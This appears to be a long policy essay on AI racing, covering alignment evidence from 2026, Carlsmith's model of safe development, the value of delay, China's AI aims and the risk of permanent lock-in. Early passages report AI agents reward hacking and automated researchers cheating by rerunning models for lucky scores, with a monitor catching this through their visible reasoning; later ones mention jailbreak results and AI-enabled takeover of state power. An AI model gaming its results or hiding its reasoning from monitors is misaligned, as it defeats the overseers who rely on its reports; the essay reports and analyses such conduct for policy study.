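In a further test, a weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The data closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for people who hope that each generation of AI will align the next. But the two models score 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model could align one far more capable than itself.

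The study's main limitation is that it covers only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark. Others may appear only when agents work for days, so testing each attempted fix requires a long run. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training during which cheating by OpenAI's agents got worse.

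The August study is consistent with the events of July. Both involved reward hacking, but in the study researchers reduced it in a model with about two billion parameters that answered benchmark questions. At OpenAI, it involved hundreds of frontier agents working together for days. The study shows that effort can reduce a failure once someone has found it and can measure it.

However, the full report shows that the small models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by about ten points or more in five of them. The capabilities check passed these methods because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor also found the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by running the same model again to try to get a lucky score. None of these cases produced a reported result. Anthropic thinks it caught most of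 the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. If they don't, developers will need to know that an automated researcher is trustworthy before they can rely on its results.

In its September 2026 system card, which reports a new model's safety tests, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low". Such a rating is the developer's own judgement about an existing model. The risk can be low because the model's aims are good or because it is too weak to do great harm. If weakness is the reason, the rating is no reason to expect low risk from the model's successors.

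This evidence makes the extreme answers in the old survey harder to defend. Karnofsky reported in 2021 that some people found the idea of misaligned AI silly or incoherent, a view that is difficult to hold after July. The view that nothing works against misalignment is also difficult to hold, because automated methods reduced every failure they were applied to. But no result from 2026 measures the chance that superintelligence escapes control, and everything that happened is consistent with an estimate of 10 per cent or of 60.

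### Carlsmith's model of safe development

To judge whether time helps, we need an account of what safety work achieves. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* gives a simple one that places AI systems on a single scale of capability. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer is safe as long as its frontier stays within its safety range.

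Whether a developer stays within the range of capabilities it can handle safely depends on three abilities. Safety progress extends that range, risk evaluation estimates how dangerous the next step would be, and capability restraint holds the frontier back when going further would be unsafe. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where toxic slime covers parts of the floor and releases poison gas if anyone touches it. The explorers have a heat lamp that can melt the slime away (safety progress) and a weak flashlight that reveals some of it (risk evaluation). They also need the restraint to stand still until they have cleared the way.

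A numerical example shows how the abilities depend on one another. Suppose a developer's range extends to 50 on an invented scale and its frontier is at 46. If the range grows by one point a month and the frontier by two, they meet after four months, at 54. From then on, the developer has to slow down to one point a month to stay within its range. If it overestimates its range by six points, it will keep advancing at two points a month for another six months and end up with systems six points beyond what it can handle. If it advances at four points a month from the start, the frontier reaches the limit of the range sooner, after about six weeks, and at a lower level of capability, just over 51.

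When several developers compete, each has its own range and frontier, but they can extend one another's ranges by sharing safety research. Carlsmith notes that the model leaves out that capability has many dimensions, that safety is a matter of degree, and that a developer able to build a system safely may still choose to build it unsafely.

*Against racing to AGI* uses the model to argue that a race makes much safety research less useful. A large part of that research evaluates risks, for example by testing for dangerous capabilities or auditing for hidden aims, and the results are of little use to a developer that cannot stop. Methods for using untrustworthy AI safely also depend on restraint, because they work only up to a certain level of capability. This argument is sound for a developer that would never stop, but competition does not always prevent developers from stopping. OpenAI reportedly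 held back GPT-6.1 Astra despite fierce commercial competition, so its test results had some use.

### Does safety research need time or better models?

In the same paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue more generally that racing reduces the total safety progress researchers make before AI reaches any given level of capability. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, for example, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before the next one replaces it, so they make less safety progress at each level.

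The usual reply is that a delay gains little because alignment research depends on frontier models. Results from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Powerful systems can also do some of the research, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made this part of their alignment plans.

This reply is partly right, but it does not refute the argument about halving. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that safety research speeds up a great deal as models improve.

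| Level of AI | Safety progress per month | Progress in 12 months | Progress in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's models | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Better models | 2 | 24 | 12 |
| Models as good as human researchers | 8 | 96 | 48 |
| Total | | 132 | 66 |

Doubling the speed halves the total, however steeply the monthly figures rise. But the reply does affect when a delay is most valuable. Six extra months with today's models would add 6 units of safety progress, while six extra months with models as good as human researchers would add 48. A developer that hurried through the two lower levels would lose 18 units and could make them up with two and a quarter extra months at the top level. This agrees with Bostrom's view that a pause is most useful once developers have a system capable of AGI. It supports moving fast now only if the developer can slow down later.

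A more radical version of the reply is that researchers can learn everything they can from a model within a few weeks. Safety progress would then come with each new model, and the remaining months would add almost nothing. The August study gives this some support, because automated researchers made large gains in two days on failures that benchmarks can measure. But it is implausible for failures like those of July, which appear only in long runs with many agents. People evidently still have a good deal to learn from existing models, since OpenAI has said that it is still reviewing how its staff missed the signs, and the independent investigators had only six days on the premises.

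People who make this reply also tend to overlook that better models speed up capability research too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models now help develop their successors and asks whether they can help alignment researchers as much. If AI made safety research eight times as fast but also shortened the top level in the table from twelve months to six weeks, that level would yield 12 units, no more than a year with today's models. Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research is extremely important because human researchers are few and slow, but he says it still matters how much time the automated researchers have.

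Competition may also reduce the safety work done each month, because a company under pressure has reason to put its staff and chips into making its models more capable. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of OpenAI, which promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a team meant to build an automated alignment researcher. The company disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports, never kept the promise. One case does not show how common this is, but it is what one would expect if racing draws effort away from safety.

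Some precautions, such as passing laws and reaching agreements between rival governments, take time but hardly depend on frontier models. Better AI may help people deliberate, but it cannot speed up legislation very much, and a race encourages companies to keep secret what the public would need to know. For these precautions, a month of delay today could be worth as much as a month of delay later.

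The dispute is therefore mostly about timing. Safety research needs both time and good models, so a delay would probably help most when models can do much of the research and their developers can still control them. Developers may not recognise that moment, given how long OpenAI took to understand what its agents were doing.

### How much must a delay reduce the risk?

Carlsmith estimates how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from misalignment to be worthwhile if there were no rival. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Like Binder, he puts the danger to humanity from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers at once, a further year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misalignment by at least a threshold amount, which falls between 0.1 and 1 percentage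 point depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today and how much to future generations.

If the risk starts moderately high, Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Amodei likewise claims a year or two would help greatly. Bostrom's assumptions are more demanding, but Carlsmith considers his annual death rate of 2.5 per cent much too high. Neither has measured how fast the risk would fall. Once little risk remains, another year cannot remove much of it. Carlsmith also criticises some advocates of caution for suggesting that a pause would be worthwhile even if the risk were 1 per cent or less, without asking how quickly safety was improving.

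A delay has to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more to be worthwhile if it could let a rival take the lead. Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent and a rival's victory would be worth half as much as the good outcome. A delay that raised the rival's chance of leading from 10 to 15 per cent would have to reduce the risk by about 2.2 percentage points, and one that raised it from 10 to 40 per cent would have to reduce the risk by 15 points. Carlsmith's low threshold is therefore a good argument for a delay that every developer observes, but a much weaker one for a delay by the leader alone.

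A delay of a few years would be most valuable if alignment is moderately hard, because the extra time could make the difference between success and disaster. If alignment is easy, developers will succeed without the delay, and if it is extremely hard, a few years may achieve almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists, think that people at current levels of intelligence cannot solve the problem, and they want to use a halt to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects that enhancing biological brains and waiting for the enhanced people to do the research would take more than a decade. People who share this pessimism have less reason to value a short delay than people who think the problem is moderately hard, unless the short delay makes a long one possible.

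Since nobody knows which of these cases is real, Carlsmith wants governments and companies to develop the ability to slow down before they know whether they will need it, which he calls "building the brakes". He argues that anyone who rejects this but admits that humanity might need a slowdown to survive is in effect saying that in those cases "our plan is to die". That criticism is fair to make of someone who would refuse to slow down whatever the evidence, but less fair to make of someone who fears that a particular attempt to slow down would fail or do harm. Carlsmith himself worries that restraint could concentrate power dangerously or help authoritarian states to catch up.

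## Is China racing to build AGI?

Whether restraint would help China catch up depends partly on what China is trying to do, and people often confuse three claims about its aims. The mildest is that China wants to lead in AI, as a country might want to lead in any important industry. A stronger claim is that it is racing to AGI, which means spending heavily and accepting risks to build AGI before the United States does. The strongest is that it seeks lasting domination over other countries through AGI.

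| Aim | Evidence that would show it | What could mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|
| To lead in AI | Public targets, subsidies, support for exports and for the use of AI in industry | Very little, since states usually announce this aim |
| To reach AGI first | Money and chips concentrated in a few very large projects, and officials who expect AGI within years | A shortage of chips can look like a lack of interest, and a state project could be secret |
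| To dominate through AGI | Plans to keep AGI from others and to use it for permanent military or political control | Ordinary military use of AI can look like part of such a plan |

The word "race" blurs these differences. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that the word suggests a finish line, with a winner and a loser. AI development has a finish line only if the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage. People who expect such an advantage are therefore more likely than others to see the competition as a race.

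### Two accounts of China's aims

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) presents China as a determined competitor. Anthropic writes that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded and highly talented laboratories trying to reach the frontier of AI. The Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, and Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories stay close to the American ones by obtaining restricted chips and by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They collect these answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In a case involving such chips, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

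Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account. The company asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and government support for exports of American AI. These measures would hurt its Chinese competitors, which often give capable models away. That does not make its claims false, and much of the evidence about chips comes from prosecutors and journalists. But the paper offers little evidence that Beijing has decided to reach AGI before the United States. Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line, and prefers "an ongoing contest for advantage".

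Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that China is not racing to build AGI. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke report that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. They also report that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and that there was no sign of an investment like the Manhattan Project. In a longer paper from the same year, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains the reasoning behind this view: a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and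 the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing one another.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagrees. Its report on AI in Wuhan treats the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek as confirmation that the US and China are racing to AGI, and says that China's government shares DeepSeek's goal of building it. But a government can want AGI eventually without giving up much to get it first.

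### What the government has announced

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. This clearly shows that China wanted to lead, but Beijing was then mostly interested in narrower applications such as facial recognition, autonomous driving and industrial automation, as a sceptic points out in *An anon asks the question*. The newsletter ChinaTalk staged this debate between the sceptic and a believer in a Chinese race in April 2025, and thought the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy.

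In spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed the need to develop AGI, the first time China's top leaders had used the term. However, the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, which does many tasks but need not match human intelligence. Sceptics point to a later article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, which contrasted the term with specialised AI and described the technology as in its early stages. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET put the Chinese term first among the misconceptions they see about China's pursuit of AGI.

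Officials' later actions are better evidence of whether China is racing to build AGI than their use of the term. The industry ministry included AGI in a funding round together with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

In August 2025 the government formally launched the AI+ Initiative, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. Gong Ke, a Chinese professor who took part in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, notes that the document never mentions AGI or chips, but says this does not mean the government fails to understand their importance. The omission is weak evidence that China is not racing to build AGI, because a plan for spreading existing AI would have no particular reason to discuss AGI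 even if the government had a separate plan for building it.

Some official language sounds competitive. *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (Wong, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 to "secure a competitive edge in AI". Two months earlier, Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi, described AI as the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". But Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition", which the believer in ChinaTalk's debate dismisses as diplomacy. One would expect all three remarks from a government that wants to lead in AI, whether or not it is in a hurry to reach AGI.

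Xi gave one of his most important speeches on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of first-hand and expert assessments by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), Loke interprets the speech as a long-term commitment to openness, with Chinese firms sharing their models and know-how with other countries. She thinks this implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months at the frontier is decisive. Her argument is somewhat persuasive, because a government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the others would be unlikely to want to give away its best models.

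But openness also suits a country that is behind. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes open models as an opportunity to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. The openness may not last. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, although laboratory leaders told Alvin Wang Graylin that they felt no pressure to stop releasing them. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* considers three possible futures: unrestricted release, restricted access of the kind Anthropic gave to its Mythos model, and full nationalisation. Nationalisation would be strong evidence of a race. Export controls would be weaker evidence, since a government that feared misuse might also introduce them.

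### Who gets the money and the chips

A state racing to AGI would probably concentrate its money in a few projects. According to the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate, China's much-advertised AI "megaproject" instead spread about $300 million over dozens of small research projects. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but this was meant to support robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as AI. By comparison, Stargate, an American project to build AI data centres, had a planned budget of $100 billion a year. The believer replies that the bank named computing centres in eight national hubs as a priority, so a good part of the money might go to large-scale computing.

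Graylin reports that the Chinese state now owns part of DeepSeek, whose valuation depends on the expectation that the state will guarantee its long-term success. Central and local governments also want shares in start-ups, but firms that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there. Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, so they have little reason to bet on AGI, though they do have good reason to want a successful AI company in their city.

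China's lack of the largest computing clusters is weak evidence about whether its leaders want AGI, because the country has too few chips to build such clusters easily even if they badly wanted it. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* quotes the analyst Chris McGuire, who considers total computing power the key factor in the competition. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

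What China does with its chips is more informative. The sceptic notes that the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small centres, many of which were partly idle. By July 2026, leading Chinese laboratories were training their best models largely on Nvidia chips accessed through partners abroad. Paul Triolo, another contributor to Graylin and colleagues, expects the first users of Huawei's new system of 8,192 linked chips to be mostly Huawei, state-backed cloud companies, telecom operators and other state-owned firms.

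None of this looks like a government gathering scarce chips for one decisive project, though that is partly because laboratories prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. Triolo also says the government is helping to decide which companies will receive chips from new Chinese factories. If most of those chips went to one or two laboratories, that would be much clearer evidence of a race than any speech.

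Rendall and colleagues conclude that, by the same standard, the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing either. They point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

### What the laboratories want

Several heads of Chinese laboratories have said they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, calls it his company's ultimate goal because, he argues, wages make up half of the world's GDP and AGI would therefore create the world's largest industry. In January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu, another laboratory, hosted a Beijing summit called AGI-Next, where leading figures from Moonshot, Alibaba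 and Tencent spoke (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Others are more doubtful, including Baidu's Robin Li, who has said that nobody yet knows how to reach AGI.

Graylin found that Chinese laboratories understand AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. He thinks this modest definition may cause misunderstandings with Americans, some of whom use the term to mean something almost godlike. The definition also suggests that the laboratories are not planning for a single moment of victory. But AI that could do most human work would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI and would be dangerous if misaligned.

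This exposes a weakness in Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, which compares American companies with the Chinese government. The United States has no Manhattan Project for AGI either. A congressional commission recommended one in 2024, but private companies are still the ones racing. If their ambitions are enough to make a race, those of DeepSeek and Moonshot should count too. The best reply is that money and chips limit how far Chinese companies can pursue their ambitions. In early 2025, no major Chinese start-up with outside investors was worth more than $3.3 billion, while OpenAI was worth $300 billion.

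The chance that a rival leads, r, therefore depends only partly on whether Beijing is racing. ChinaTalk's debate covers China's intentions and deliberately leaves aside what it could achieve. Chinese companies a few months behind the Americans could take the lead if the Americans stopped for a year, even if nobody in Beijing had decided to race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence supports a short American slowdown more strongly than a long halt that China does not join.

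### Military use and safety practice

Anthropic reports that strategists in China's military see "intelligentization", their word for equipping the armed forces with AI, as the way to catch up with and eventually surpass the US military. The military has bought AI systems from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek models that it uses to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. This shows that it takes AI seriously and competes with the American military, but it is not evidence of a race to AGI, because the military is using existing models. The Pentagon also buys AI and more than doubled its budget request for it between 2021 and 2024.

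The claim that China seeks domination through AGI has the least public evidence. China would be unlikely to publish such a plan, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring. But Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. There are some signs of growing secrecy, though. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. One published strategy for turning AI into lasting political advantage comes from the United States, where Amodei proposed in a 2024 essay that a coalition of democracies develop AI quickly while restricting its rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies in exchange for AI's benefits or face a militarily superior coalition.

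Safety practice matters because a careless rival could cause a catastrophe even if it was in no hurry. To support its warning about Chinese carelessness, Anthropic writes that in 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The paper's text does not identify the laboratories or who counted them, so the figures are hard to check. They also cover only published results, and a laboratory may test its models without publishing.

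The other statistic comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body. When its testers used a common jailbreaking technique, which words requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. This result covers only one model from 2025 and one technique. Anthropic adds that an independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused dangerous requests about weapons far less often than American models did. These results are fairly good evidence that Chinese models are easier to misuse. They show much less about the risk of misalignment, because a model can refuse every malicious request and still pursue aims of its own.

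Graylin's impressions from Shanghai support Anthropic's general point. He found that Chinese frontier laboratories usually treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. Regulators still focus on politically sensitive content, and the laboratories pay almost no attention to loss of control. Several people told him that American chip restrictions make this worse, because laboratories with little computing power test less thoroughly. That may be true, but people who want more chips have a reason to say it.

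There was also evidence of change in 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's collection, says that Xi's July speech contains his first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI specifically. She is not sure that he means the same thing by it as Western alignment researchers do. Triolo is more hopeful and describes a growing network of institutions that evaluate advanced models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also develops frontier models, may be the most technically capable of them, but there is little public evidence that it can demand access to companies' models before release.

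Beijing has been willing to slow companies down to control what their products tell people. Baidu showed its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulations and a licence before it could offer it to the general public. A government desperate to win would probably not have held back a leading product for this reason. But this kind of caution protects the Party from embarrassment and does little against misaligned AI. China may therefore be less hurried than American debate assumes but also less careful, which would make its lack of hurry less reassuring.

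### How American companies have used the race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes how American companies began to invoke a race with China soon after the 2017 plan. When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restrictions on innovations such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors then used the argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

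Companies have pointed to a race with China to defend a wide range of policies. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, finds the race cited in arguments against antitrust and privacy rules and for public funding. *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI has used it to oppose rules on copyrighted training data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. Soon afterwards he launched a fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Fear of China helped to justify tight controls on chips under Joe Biden, and has helped to justify lighter rules for AI companies under Donald Trump.

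But commercial motives explain only part of this history. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, attributes the cold-war framing largely to officials and policy experts who regard AI as crucial to national security. Some people who feared catastrophe from AI also helped to shape American policy. Transformer lists CSET and the research organisation RAND among the groups that appear to have influenced Biden's approach. Both received money from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded. Transformer discloses that the foundation, since renamed, is also its own main funder. Karnofsky feared a similar outcome when he wrote that warnings about powerful AI could lead officials to want it first.

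This history is not evidence about China's aims. Arms manufacturers profited from the Cold War, but the Soviet missiles were real. Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian who does not sell AI models, sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He may be wrong about the second, but showing that would take evidence from China. The industry's profits are a reason to check its factual claims, such as Wang's figure for Chinese spending, before Congress acts on them.

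### Does talk of a race create one?

A false belief that a race is under way could start one. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that race rhetoric could do harm whether or not anyone was racing. Rendall and colleagues think that American talk of a race, as well as American racing itself, could push China to start racing.

To show that American statements changed Chinese policy on AGI, one would need to find a policy change that followed them, find Chinese officials who gave them as a reason, and rule out other causes, especially American actions and progress in AI. No public evidence yet meets this test. The best-documented Chinese reactions are to American actions. In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on the telecommunications company ZTE. Within weeks, according to Loke, Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for",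 and a debate began about which parts of the chip supply chain China should bring home. The research firm Rhodium Group describes a similar snowball effect today, in which American technology controls and Chinese responses lead to further escalation on both sides.

Chinese influence on American policy is easier to find than the reverse. China's 2017 plan immediately alarmed American technology and defence circles. In 2021 an American commission on AI and national security, led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, cited "China's plans, resources and progress" as a cause for concern. It recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls in October 2022. In this case, China's stated ambitions helped to change American policy, although the commission was also responding to real Chinese progress.

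The reaction to the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026 shows how talk of a race can affect a call for restraint. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) appeared four days later in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The commentators it quotes see little difference between Amodei and the officials who rejected his idea, because they think both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, says that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, says that Americans expect other countries to treat them the way Americans would treat those countries.

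This is partly propaganda, but Amodei did ask for stricter chip controls in the same essay, so the commentators did not have to invent the connection. Ma's suspicion also resembles David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. Still, nobody in the article urges Beijing to build AGI first. They ask for coordination and open development, as expected in an English-language newspaper for foreigners. What officials tell Chinese engineers and investors would be better evidence of a change in policy.

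A mistaken belief in a race can do harm even if the rival never reacts. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's haste largely on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. The project accepted, among other risks, a small chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. The paper also says that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past. But an American government that dismissed a real Chinese programme might notice it too late to respond.

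ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that a radical centralisation of resources and a new tone in public statements could signal a shift towards a programme to build AGI. By the summer of 2026 the state had acquired part of DeepSeek and was reportedly considering limits on the export of advanced models. Those are steps in that direction, but Xi was still publicly promising to share Chinese AI with the world.

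## How bad would a rival's victory be compared with misaligned AI?

If a Chinese laboratory built AGI first, the result might be fairly mild. China could sell AI to most of the world and gain influence while other countries still governed themselves. People who put competition first usually fear something much worse, that a government will use AI to rule everyone else and nobody will ever be able to remove it. How bad a rival's victory would be therefore depends mainly on how likely a lead is to turn into such rule.

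Even this outcome seems milder than the worst one for misaligned AI, in which everyone dies. Most people under a harsh dictatorship still live, raise children and enjoy some of their time. *Against racing to AGI* notes that extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but then sets the point aside. Governments may not see it that way. In a 2025 strategy paper quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

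Extinction is also permanent, whereas dictatorships have so far been temporary. How much this matters depends on whose lives one counts. For people alive today, a tyranny that outlasts them is about equally bad whether it falls in two hundred years or never. Someone who also counts later generations would see two hundred years of tyranny as a terrible but small part of a long future, so their comparison depends on whether AI could make such rule last indefinitely.

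### Repression without human enforcers

Anthropic describes the mechanism that people fear most, which is that AI could replace the people rulers depend on. Rulers cannot watch and arrest everybody themselves, so they need police, soldiers, censors and officials, and this has always limited what they can do. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report on how small groups could seize power, also notes that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. If soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, the government may fall within days. A government that used machines for the watching and the shooting would no longer depend on soldiers' obedience.

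AI-assisted repression already exists in Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. Anthropic says that China's exports of such technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. But people still staff the police stations in Xinjiang, so it is better evidence of how AI can help human enforcers than of how a regime would fare without them.

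People could lose their influence even without a tyrant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, including through voting and consumer choice. A general strike, for example, puts little pressure on a government that hardly needs workers. This could happen in a democracy as well as in China.

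There are two reasons to doubt that rulers will soon replace the people who carry out repression with AI. Much of the work is physical, and robots have improved more slowly than software. A ruler who replaces his guards with AI also has to trust the AI. He no longer risks his guards changing sides, but if the AI is misaligned, it is more dangerous than a disloyal guard.

An American victory in the AI race would do less to prevent automated repression in China than American debate suggests. A government needs capable AI to automate its police, but not the best in the world. If China stayed a year behind the United States, it could still do in 2031 what it might otherwise have done in 2030. An American lead would protect Chinese citizens only if the United States used it to keep the necessary chips from China permanently or to force political change there. A lead matters more to whether one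 country can rule others, since that depends on how far ahead it is.

### Could a regime last forever?

Karnofsky's ranking of outcomes depends on lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later made a much fuller case in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain moment if its long-run future was quite uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, human extinction is also a form of lock-in.

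The argument has three steps. First, AGI would let a regime preserve detailed values without loss. Its founders could store a mind that understood their wishes, and later generations could ask it about situations the founders never imagined. Second, AI systems could carry out those wishes faithfully. If a system's values might have drifted, the regime could start a fresh copy with the original values and ask it to judge, or put the question to many copies and follow the majority. Third, a regime that already dominated the world could prevent its overthrow by producing as many loyal AI systems as it needed and storing copies of itself in many places.

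Suppose each copy of an AI has a 1 per cent chance of making a certain mistake. If the copies err independently, the majority of three will make it about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. But extra copies will not help if they all share a flaw from training, because they will make the same mistake together. Copying therefore protects very well against damaged hardware but much less well against misaligned values.

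Forethought also goes through the reasons why governments have fallen in the past and explains how AGI could remove each of them.

| Source of instability | Example | How AGI could remove it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A single power could dominate the world | Rivals, if nobody achieves dominance |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop human ageing | Rulers who change their minds |
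| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant regime could control new inventions or halt progress | Inventions that the regime itself needs |
| Revolt from within | Soldiers or security forces carry out a coup or allow one | Loyal AI could replace them | Misaligned AI, or quarrels among the rulers |

The importance of the second row is disputed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Forethought also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, dictators mostly lose power for reasons other than aging, so it matters more whether AI can replace the people who overthrow them.

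Forethought's three researchers claim only that lock-in is feasible, and mostly leave open how likely it is. They concede that perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution that its founders could never change. They are confident that values could be stored and that a regime that already dominates could be defended. They are less confident that AI could be kept faithful to its original aims, because AI systems may need to learn, and learning may change their values. They are especially confident that a society willing to stagnate could stay stable on Earth for millions of years. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside possible alien civilisations.

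To last that long, a regime would have to be almost incapable of failure. With a constant 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have an even chance of surviving for about 700 years, longer than most states in history. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. Nobody has built an institution anywhere near that reliable. Forethought's partial answer is that a regime need not be so stable at first. It could secure itself for a few decades and use that time to secure itself for centuries. The danger is therefore greatest if the regime has no serious enemies while it does this.

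Stability can be good, and Forethought mentions human rights as something people may want to make permanent. Permanently ruling out tyranny would also require the ability to lock something in.

### From first place to domination

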